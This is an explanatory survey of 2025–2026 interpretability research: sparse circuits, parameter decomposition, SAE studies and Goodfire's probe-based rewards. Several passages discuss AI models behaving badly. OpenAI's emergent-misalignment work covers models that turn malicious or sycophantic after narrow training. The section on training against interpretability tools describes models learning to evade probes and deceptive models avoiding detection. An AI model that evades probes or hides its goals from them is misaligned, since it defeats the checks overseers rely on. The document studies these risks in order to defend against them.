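The 2026 replication comes from the Anthropic Fellows programme, in which outside researchers work with mentors from the field. Its author trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and used OpenAI's pruning method to find circuits for three tasks:

- Complete a sentence such as "when Leo fell asleep," with "he" or "she".
- Complete a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name.
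- Decide whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

OpenAI's main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

But a small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily what the model uses. Earlier studies had found that similar pruning could make even networks with random weights do well on image tasks. The author therefore tried a nonsense version of the first task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The genuine task needed only about ten nodes, so pruning does find smaller circuits for real tasks, but the model shouldn't have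 a circuit for the nonsense task at all.

The circuits for genuine tasks also worked differently from the full models. In one full model, an attention head attended from the last token to the name. Pruning removed the parts that directed this attention, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were close to zero except on names. Another circuit used a node to distinguish questions from statements, but in the full model that node's activity at the end of a sentence didn't distinguish them.

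The clearest test used the second task. Pruning used pairs of names of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by picking the opposite of the second's. These rules give the same answers for Leo and Mia, but for Leo and Samuel the second rule is always wrong. The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule, unlike the full model.

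A pruned circuit can get an artificially good score through the operation that rescales the residual stream before the output. Suppose the full model's final vector has a component of 100 towards the right answer and 100 in other directions. Rescaled to length 1, it has about 0.71 towards the right answer. If pruning leaves 5 towards the right answer and 1 in other directions, rescaling gives 0.98, so a circuit with a twentieth of the original signal produces a more confident output than the full model. With the rescaling factors fixed at their original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the factors improved the circuits' performance on same-gender pairs in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete solution.

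These experiments don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because OpenAI fixed the removed nodes at their average values, whereas the replication set them to zero, which usually produced smaller circuits. The author later thought that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The author stressed that the results are evidence against the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising.

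Gao and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces nodes outside the circuit with their values on other text and also swaps values within the circuit that the explanation treats as equivalent. They defended the use of averages by arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than help it. That argument is reasonable for a circuit picked in advance, but pruning searches for the combinations that perform best, so it may find the rare ones that help. The nonsense task shows that such combinations exist, at least when the removed nodes are set to zero.

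A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple components, reported similar problems. In a large network, a search can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out, so the network still gives the right answer. The commenter suggested removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

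The criticism affects some of OpenAI's results more than others. The bracket circuit predicted mistakes that the researchers then found in the full model, which is good evidence that it describes something real. The finding that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller depends much more on pruning. The researchers pruned the dense models in the same way, but the replication's author recommended checking whether the comparison changes with a more faithful method, as it still might.

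### When does a single weight matter?

One way to avoid the problem is to study each weight within the full model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give a fuller account of the method behind *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. For each weight they sample from the MLP layers, they:

1. set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most;
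2. show these tokens and their surroundings to a language model, which writes up to 100 short programs that try to predict where the weight matters;
3. test each program by restoring the weight only where the program says it matters, and then only everywhere else.

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at the places a program predicts reduces the increase to 0.0001, the program has recovered 90% of the effect. If restoring the weight everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0008, those other places account for 20%. The program's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. One weight in OpenAI's model passed with a program that checks for the words "import" and "from".

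A program might describe only the text used to write it, so the researchers also tested the programs on new text. In the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten new samples had to pass and be clearly distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
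| Dense model from the replication | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The middle column matches the figures in the conference abstract. The strictest test cuts the share in OpenAI's model to 15% but also widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models.

Part of that gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model changes so little that the effect is hard to measure. But the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed.

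The absolute figures are less reliable than the ranking. They changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, and stronger models identified more weights as interpretable. The programs can also use only nearby tokens, so they miss weights that respond to meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes or how it combines with other weights. Their study therefore supports the claim that sparse training makes the parts of a model more readable, but it can't replace a faithful method for finding circuits.

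### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other researchers have looked for ways to make models more readable without removing almost every connection. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a pretrained model and trains it further to make its attention patterns sparse while keeping the original loss. This avoids training from scratch, but it mostly affects which tokens attend to one another, so the MLP neurons could still be polysemantic.

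In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) returned to sparse activations, an approach Anthropic had tried and rejected by 2023. They trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active on any token.

A sample of 100 neurons from the sparse model averaged 0.87 on an automated interpretability score, where chance is 0.5. A dense model of the same width scored 0.67, and a dense model with the same loss scored 0.61. In a manual inspection of 20 random neurons from the sparse model, each responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

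This supports the view that Anthropic's one-neuron example depended on neurons being scarce. Korznikov and colleagues found that, in their models, the loss was roughly proportional to

M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels this out.

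The sparse model still needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. It also has to compute the input to all 8,192 neurons before selecting the eight to keep. Children's stories, like OpenAI's simple Python code, contain few rare features, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

Researchers can also use a readable model to test dictionary learning, because they know which units the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of such a model, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. They compared the direction that each neuron writes to the residual stream with the closest latent. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This test favours transcoders, since the layer has almost exactly the form of a transcoder, unlike an ordinary MLP layer. Even so, the transcoder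 recovered the true directions only approximately.

### OpenAI's continued use of sparse autoencoders

OpenAI used weight-sparse training alongside SAEs rather than as a replacement for them. In 2025, it used an SAE with about two million latents to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then one of its main commercial models. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad advice, makes it behave maliciously on unrelated topics. OpenAI wanted a method based on activations because a model's written reasoning may not stay informative, and some models don't write any.

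In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared the model's latents before and after such training and found that latents for "misaligned personas" became more active. Strengthening these latents made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing them made a misaligned model behave better. Achyuta Rajaram and Dan Mossing worked on both this study and the weight-sparse transformers.

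Two weeks or so after presenting the weight-sparse models, OpenAI published another SAE study. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to find the latents that cause a behaviour without needing an earlier version of the model for comparison. Removing two million latents one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated each latent's effect with

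δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation vector and ā is its average over many prompts. The vector g measures how a small change in the activations would affect the loss on a particular response. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active and makes that response more likely. The researchers then took the difference in scores between good and bad responses to the same prompts.

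They applied this to a model trained to give inaccurate health information and to one that sometimes agreed inappropriately with users' beliefs. In both cases, the new method found more latents that could change the behaviour than a simple comparison of activations did. The same latent, which responded to heated political argument, ranked first in both. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate agreement by 40%.

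In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents that become less active after training on bad advice. The latent whose activity fell most seemed to represent the usual persona of a helpful assistant. Restoring its activity brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models tested, without making their answers incoherent.

These studies use SAEs to suggest causes that researchers hadn't thought of, a use that Google DeepMind's negative results don't rule out. The attribution study compares two ways of choosing latents, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method without an SAE would have changed the behaviour as well. But an SAE can be applied to GPT-4o as it is, whereas a weight-sparse model of similar ability would be far too expensive to train.

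OpenAI therefore took up interpretable training alongside its SAE research. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues hoped to scale their techniques to larger models, either by extracting sparse circuits from dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones. The replication and the study of individual weights were done outside OpenAI, so they don't show how far the company has pursued either plan.

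## Goodfire and other start-ups

Goodfire, a start-up that develops and sells interpretability tools, also began with SAEs. By 2026, it was decomposing models' weights as well as their activations, and using its tools to influence what models learn. Another start-up, Guide Labs, pursued a different form of interpretable training from OpenAI's, building a long list of named concepts into the last step of a language model.

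### Why Goodfire looked beyond sparse autoencoders

The research listed on Goodfire's website begins in September 2024 with a study that used SAEs to steer Meta's Llama 3. A study of the larger Llama 3.3 70B followed in December. In October 2025, Goodfire described a commercial use of probes on SAE latents, which detect personal information for the technology company Rakuten. Detecting personal information is a classification task, and Google DeepMind had found SAE probes worse than simple linear probes at classification.

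In the 2025 Goodfire essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, chief executive Eric Ho described SAEs and transcoders as methods that can scale with computing power, and said the company was developing another, parameter decomposition. In the company's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Tom McGrath gave two reasons for going beyond SAEs.

His first reason is that many representations are curved, while an SAE describes activations as sums of straight directions. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. If an SAE has four evenly spaced latents and can use only one at a time, the worst-placed times are 45° from the nearest latent, and the squared error there is 0.5. With 12 latents, it falls to about 0.07. A bigger dictionary keeps improving the reconstruction, but it splits one continuous quantity into more and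 more separate features. If the SAE can use two latents at a time, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction, but nothing in the dictionary shows that together they represent a circle. Ho cites other researchers who found such shapes in real language models, which represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

McGrath's second reason is that researchers need to explain weights and gradients as well as activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), a paper mostly from Goodfire, makes the same case in more detail. A transcoder imitates a layer with a different kind of function, so it is hard to relate the transcoder's latents to the layer's weights. This makes it difficult to predict the effect of editing the weights, or how the model will behave on text unlike the text used to study it.

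### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into simple parts and looks for the few parts that matter for each input. The method that Bushnaq and colleagues use writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Part c takes an activation vector x, computes the single number v_c · x, and adds that multiple of u_c to the output. It therefore reads along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. The matrix Δ is whatever the parts leave out. The researchers call the parts subcomponents because a complete mechanism may need several of them in different matrices. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can describe mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

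Unlike a transcoder, this method keeps the model's own activation functions. Any selection of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original model's weights.

The method has gone through three versions:

- *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* split a model into components that were each as large as the whole model, and used gradients to estimate which ones mattered for an input. It was too expensive for anything but toy models.
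- *Stochastic parameter decomposition* (June 2025) introduced the smaller subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. This version also replaced the gradient estimates with random removals.
- *Adversarial parameter decomposition*, the version of 2026, also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

To decide which subcomponents matter, a second network assigns each of them an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The training program then replaces the weight matrix with

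W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

where each mask m_c can take any value from g_c to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays. One with an importance of 0 may be fully present, half present or absent, and the model's predictions should stay the same in every case. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

Requiring this for every combination of masks is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only tests removing them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter rule. The parameter-decomposition researcher who commented on the replication of OpenAI's circuits recommended a test of this kind.

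Random masks may miss harmful combinations. Suppose that of 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, 50 each add 0.1 to the score and 50 each subtract 0.1. If each has a 50% chance of being removed, the score typically changes by about 0.5. But removing only the 50 that add to the score lowers it by 5. The 2026 version looks for such combinations by adjusting the masks step by step to make the predictions as wrong as possible.

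Training adjusts the subcomponents and the network that assigns importance, so as to minimise a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the change in the model's predictions under random masks;
- the change under the worst masks that the search finds;
- the total importance of all the subcomponents, so that few of them matter on any one token;
- a penalty on subcomponents that matter on many tokens;
- the size of the remainder.

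The fourth quantity discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each on 100 tokens. Total importance is 200 whether the subcomponent stays whole or splits in two, so the third quantity gives no reason to split it. The fourth is n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens. This is about 1,530 for the combined subcomponent and 1,332 for the two separate ones together, so splitting is better. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and say a principled one is still missing.

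### What parameter decomposition found in a four-layer model

The largest language model the researchers have fully decomposed this way has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They left the embeddings out and split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered on any one token.

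To see how much of the model's ability the decomposition preserves, they compared its loss with the original model's loss at earlier stages of training:

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
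| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the subcomponents together reproduce the model well, but the few that researchers would read for a given token reproduce it much less well. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the result for these few is still about as good as the 10% that OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 scored at a single layer, though they warn that the comparison depends on how efficiently each model was trained. The comparison is also between a tiny model and one of the largest of its time.

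The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. After the adversary had searched for harmful masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones was 0.83 (it is zero for identical predictions). After 320 steps, it was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers want more robustness, though they don't know how much is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would never line up in practice, as in the example with 100 subcomponents.

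The strict masking rule prevents feature splitting. Without it, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every training example, mark only that one as important, and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly while explaining nothing. The rule requires that those components also not degrade the outputs on all the other examples, even when partly switched on. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). In transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

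The comparison with transcoders is otherwise closer. When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, their method lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But they had trained their method to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When both had the same training goal, the advantage disappeared, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training goal. In a test where a language model picked the odd one out among text examples, the subcomponents were about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

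Parameter decomposition also covers attention, which Anthropic's attribution graphs took as given. Splitting the weight matrices that produce queries and keys also splits the attention scores. Ignoring the effect of distance between tokens, the score between activation vectors x and y is

Σ_c,c′ (v_c · x)(u_c · u_c′)(v_c′ · y)

where c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. Each term is the contribution of one pair. In the second layer, a single pair accounted for most of the attention to recent tokens. It was strongest in one attention head but also active in others, and when the researchers removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of this mechanism.

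The method also shows that a small circuit can mislead. The model gives a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". A circuit of 14 subcomponents makes the same prediction if everything else is removed in a convenient way, but it fails completely under adversarial masks. For the shorter text "< u", a circuit found with adversarial masks contained 162 subcomponents. The 14-subcomponent circuit is still informative, because removing two of its subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

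To test whether they understood the weights well enough to edit them, the researchers changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects elsewhere. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did better than the manual edit. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but more on other text. The researchers picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for emoticons, so the result shows that such an edit can work, but not that it typically would.

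### Choosing what a model learns

On 5 February 2026, the same day as McGrath's essay, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. Ho had guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full-time on interpretability, so the round came to about $1 million for each of them. The round shows that investors had become willing to fund the field on a large scale, but not which method they favoured. Goodfire sells a platform for studying, changing and monitoring models, and also uses its tools to look for scientific discoveries in models of biology. It said it was beginning to put more effort into training.

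McGrath calls this part of the programme intentional design. Developers usually choose the data, train the model, test it and try again. He wants them to see what the model would learn from each training example and to choose which parts it keeps.

He illustrates this with a text that solves simple maths problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, Goodfire computes a score for each SAE latent:

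sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(xₜ) (dᵢ · gₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, fᵢ(xₜ) is the latent's strength at token t, and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient gₜ describes how a small change in the residual stream at that token would affect the training loss. Suppose a latent has strength 2 at one of two tokens, where dᵢ · gₜ is −0.3, and is inactive at the other. Its score is the average of 2 × −0.3 and 0, which is −0.3. The negative sign means that strengthening the latent would reduce the loss, so training tends to strengthen it.

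In the pirate example, the scores identify latents for pirate speech, but also latents for encouraging language and for transitions that begin with "So". A developer could ask in ordinary words for the model to stop talking like a pirate, and a program could use these labels to find the matching part of the update. McGrath also imagines a language model that uses written principles to decide what another model should learn from each example.

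The score resembles the one OpenAI used to find latents behind bad responses, but OpenAI applied its score to the behaviour of a finished model. McGrath calls his version "somewhat hacky" and says that intentional design needs better ways of interpreting gradients. Under the formula, a latent that is inactive on the training text always scores zero, so the method can't show that training is about to create a feature the model doesn't use yet.

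Finding the pirate directions is easier than stopping the model from learning them. The obvious approach is to remove the direction d from the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

According to McGrath, this eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. Suppose the training text rewards raising the score for pirate words by 6. Moving the activations one unit along d raises the score by 3, while one unit along some other direction raises it by 1. Ordinary training would mostly use d. If developers block d, the model can still get the full rise by moving six units in the other direction, and the training loss keeps rewarding that.

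McGrath therefore wants methods that don't work against what the training data rewards. He says some algorithms can keep the maths and leave out the pirate speech, but he doesn't report results for this example. He lists several published methods that inspired Goodfire's, and says current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits.

Like OpenAI's weight-sparse training, intentional design takes place during training, but it has a different purpose. A model that has learned maths without pirate speech may have neurons just as polysemantic as before. Developers still need an SAE, a probe or another tool to read it, and they can select only among the things that tool can identify. Intentional design therefore depends on progress in decomposing ordinary models.

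### Using a probe as the reward

Goodfire's most detailed test of the approach targeted false claims, or hallucinations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, to make fewer false claims and correct those it had made. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and learns from a score, the reward. Computing that score by checking facts with a large model and web search is expensive, so the researchers trained probes to predict the result of that check from Gemma's activations.

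They started with a dataset of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, identified the factual claims in Gemma's answers, checked them on the web and supplied the labels for the probes. The finished system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the words that make up each factual claim, and a second estimates whether the claim is false.
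2. If it probably is, the system shows the claim to the model in a separate context. The model can maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text.
4. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score also depends on whether the response is clear and relevant, which the original model judges in words.

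The probes read a frozen copy of the model to make cheating harder. If they read the activations of the model in training, that model could learn to change its activations without improving its answers. With a frozen copy, it can raise its score only by writing different text, though it could still learn to write text that fools the probes.

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced false claims by 58%. In the full system, the model writes 32 possible responses to each suspected false claim, the probes help select one, and the system inserts it into the answer. The reduction has three parts:

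| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Seeing the inserted corrections changes what the model writes next | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

A developer who used the trained model without the probes would reduce hallucinations by 10%, not 58%. The original model, without additional training, reduced them by roughly 31% when the researchers combined it with the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections. So around half of the headline figure was available without using features as rewards. The funding round announcement says that Goodfire cut hallucinations "by half", but doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the probes and corrections.

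The system also missed many errors, detecting only 56% of the trained model's false claims. It corrected 22% of the claims it detected, properly retracted 36% and handled 42% badly, so it directly resolved about a third of all false claims.

The trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't improve simply by making fewer claims. With corrections inserted, however, the average fell to 59.1. The trained model scored about as well as the original on most standard benchmarks, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons.

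Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The probes were also better than Gemma's own ratings for choosing among its responses. With 256 responses to choose from, the probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma rated highest on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that its ratings didn't reliably reflect.

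The evaluation's main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If Gemini repeatedly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes may learn to reward such claims, and the evaluation will count them as successes. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Whether training on a tool spoils it as a test

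Many AI safety researchers are wary of training models on the output of interpretability tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei discussed using interpretability like a test set, the data developers hold back from training to check a model fairly. If developers train against the same tools, a model may learn to pass while still having the problem the check was meant to detect.

Suppose developers produce 100 models, 10 of which are deceptive, and a test catches nine of the ten. About 1% of the 91 models that pass are deceptive. The developers then train the nine against the test until they pass too. Six become honest, and three learn to avoid detection. All 100 models now pass, and 4% of them are deceptive. Training has reduced the number of deceptive models from ten to four, but the developers can no longer use the test to identify any of them.

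McGrath accepts that simple versions of the idea fail because a model trained directly to lower a probe's reading learns to evade the probe. But he says fairly simple changes, such as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, have worked in Goodfire's experiments.

Prasad and colleagues tested this by running the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes selected successful corrections and retractions about as well as before. This is encouraging, since training had rewarded high scores on those same probes. But the test covered only one kind of behaviour in a single training run of 360 steps. The researchers say that learning to correct errors was easier for the model than evading the probes, and they accept that further training might change this. Deception could also be a harder case, because it involves hiding something, whereas a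 false claim is often just a mistake.

McGrath also replies that developers could train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run on every example, so SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition would suit training. Developers test a model thoroughly only once before release, so they could test with methods that use more compute, such as AI agents that investigate a model or language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

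This would help only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and a model that learned to represent concepts differently could defeat several tools at once. He is more optimistic about flexible tools that depend less on such assumptions. He says all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

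I think the objection is serious for hidden goals and deception, where developers most need an independent check, and weaker for hallucinations, because people can check facts without looking inside the model. *Features as Rewards* used web search for its final evaluation, so its main result doesn't depend on a probe that training might have made unreliable.

### Guide Labs' built-in concepts

Guide Labs trains models to use concepts that people have named in advance. It released an 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that the model can trace any token it produces to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. A technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June.

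The company first needed a list of concepts and examples of each. It had an automated system tag millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to recognise them. That model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

Steerling itself is a transformer with an extra module just before the output. If h is the transformer's final vector for a token, the module splits it into three parts:

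h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum contains the named concepts, where kᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and Kᵢ is its direction. The second contains about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is the remainder. The model scores each possible token by taking the dot product of h with that token's direction, so the score splits into the same three parts. If "dessert" is present at a strength of 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 4 with the direction for "cake", the concept adds exactly 3.6 to the score for "cake".

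Training rewards the model for predicting text, for detecting the named concepts in each passage and for using the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss. Another term discourages the two groups from representing the same information. The training program also replaces the model's concept strengths with the correct labels, always at first and later half the time. Otherwise, the model could use small differences in a concept's strength to carry unrelated information.

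The exactness of the split, which Guide Labs emphasises, means little on its own, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out and so the three parts always add up to h. Adding an SAE's reconstruction error to its reconstruction gives an equally exact split. The share of the prediction that passes through the concepts matters more, and Guide Labs measured it at about 88%. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read. The directions of the named concepts do tend to favour related words. A language model rated how well they matched their labels, giving an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

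The module also explains only the final step. It shows that "dessert" raised the score for "cake", but not how the transformer's earlier layers detected that the text was about dessert. Those layers have ordinary dense weights, and their neurons may be as polysemantic as those of any other model. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, researchers can trace some computations from input to output, but nobody has named the concepts in advance.

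Developers can also use the concepts' directions to steer the model, although suppressing a concept takes some care. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing from the output, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their directions pointed slightly the opposite way. The company therefore lowers only the scores of words related to the concept.

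### The cost of Steerling and the evidence for it

Guide Labs reports a much smaller penalty for its concept module than OpenAI did for weight sparsity. The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters, a share that would shrink in larger models if the list of concepts stayed the same. On standard benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ from Steerling in data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. For example, Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks, while most language models generate one token at a time.

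To measure more directly how much the module reduces performance, the company trained smaller models with and without it. It concluded that the reduction is small and stays fixed as models scale, and that its measures of interpretability improve with more compute. But the small models with concepts cover only about a 30-fold range of compute, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of them. A formula fitted to these small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72 given the difference in compute, but this checks the prediction only for models with concepts. The small models without concepts also stopped far below Steerling's scale, so the claim that the gap stays small at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

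The claim about training data is weaker than it sounds in the announcement. In the technical report, Guide Labs explains that Steerling finds training passages that resemble its output. The company doesn't estimate whether the output would have been different without those passages, and it says the method isn't a causal account.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes the more basic objection that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it appear interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions. The architecture largely addresses this for the last step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score for every token. But a concept's label can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, if the strength of the "dessert" concept also carried information about the writer's mood, the model would use that information, but a reader would see only the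 label "dessert".

These performance and interpretability figures all come from Guide Labs. Outsiders can run the model and test whether its labels predict what it does, but they can't easily repeat the training experiments because Guide Labs' public software package doesn't include the training code.
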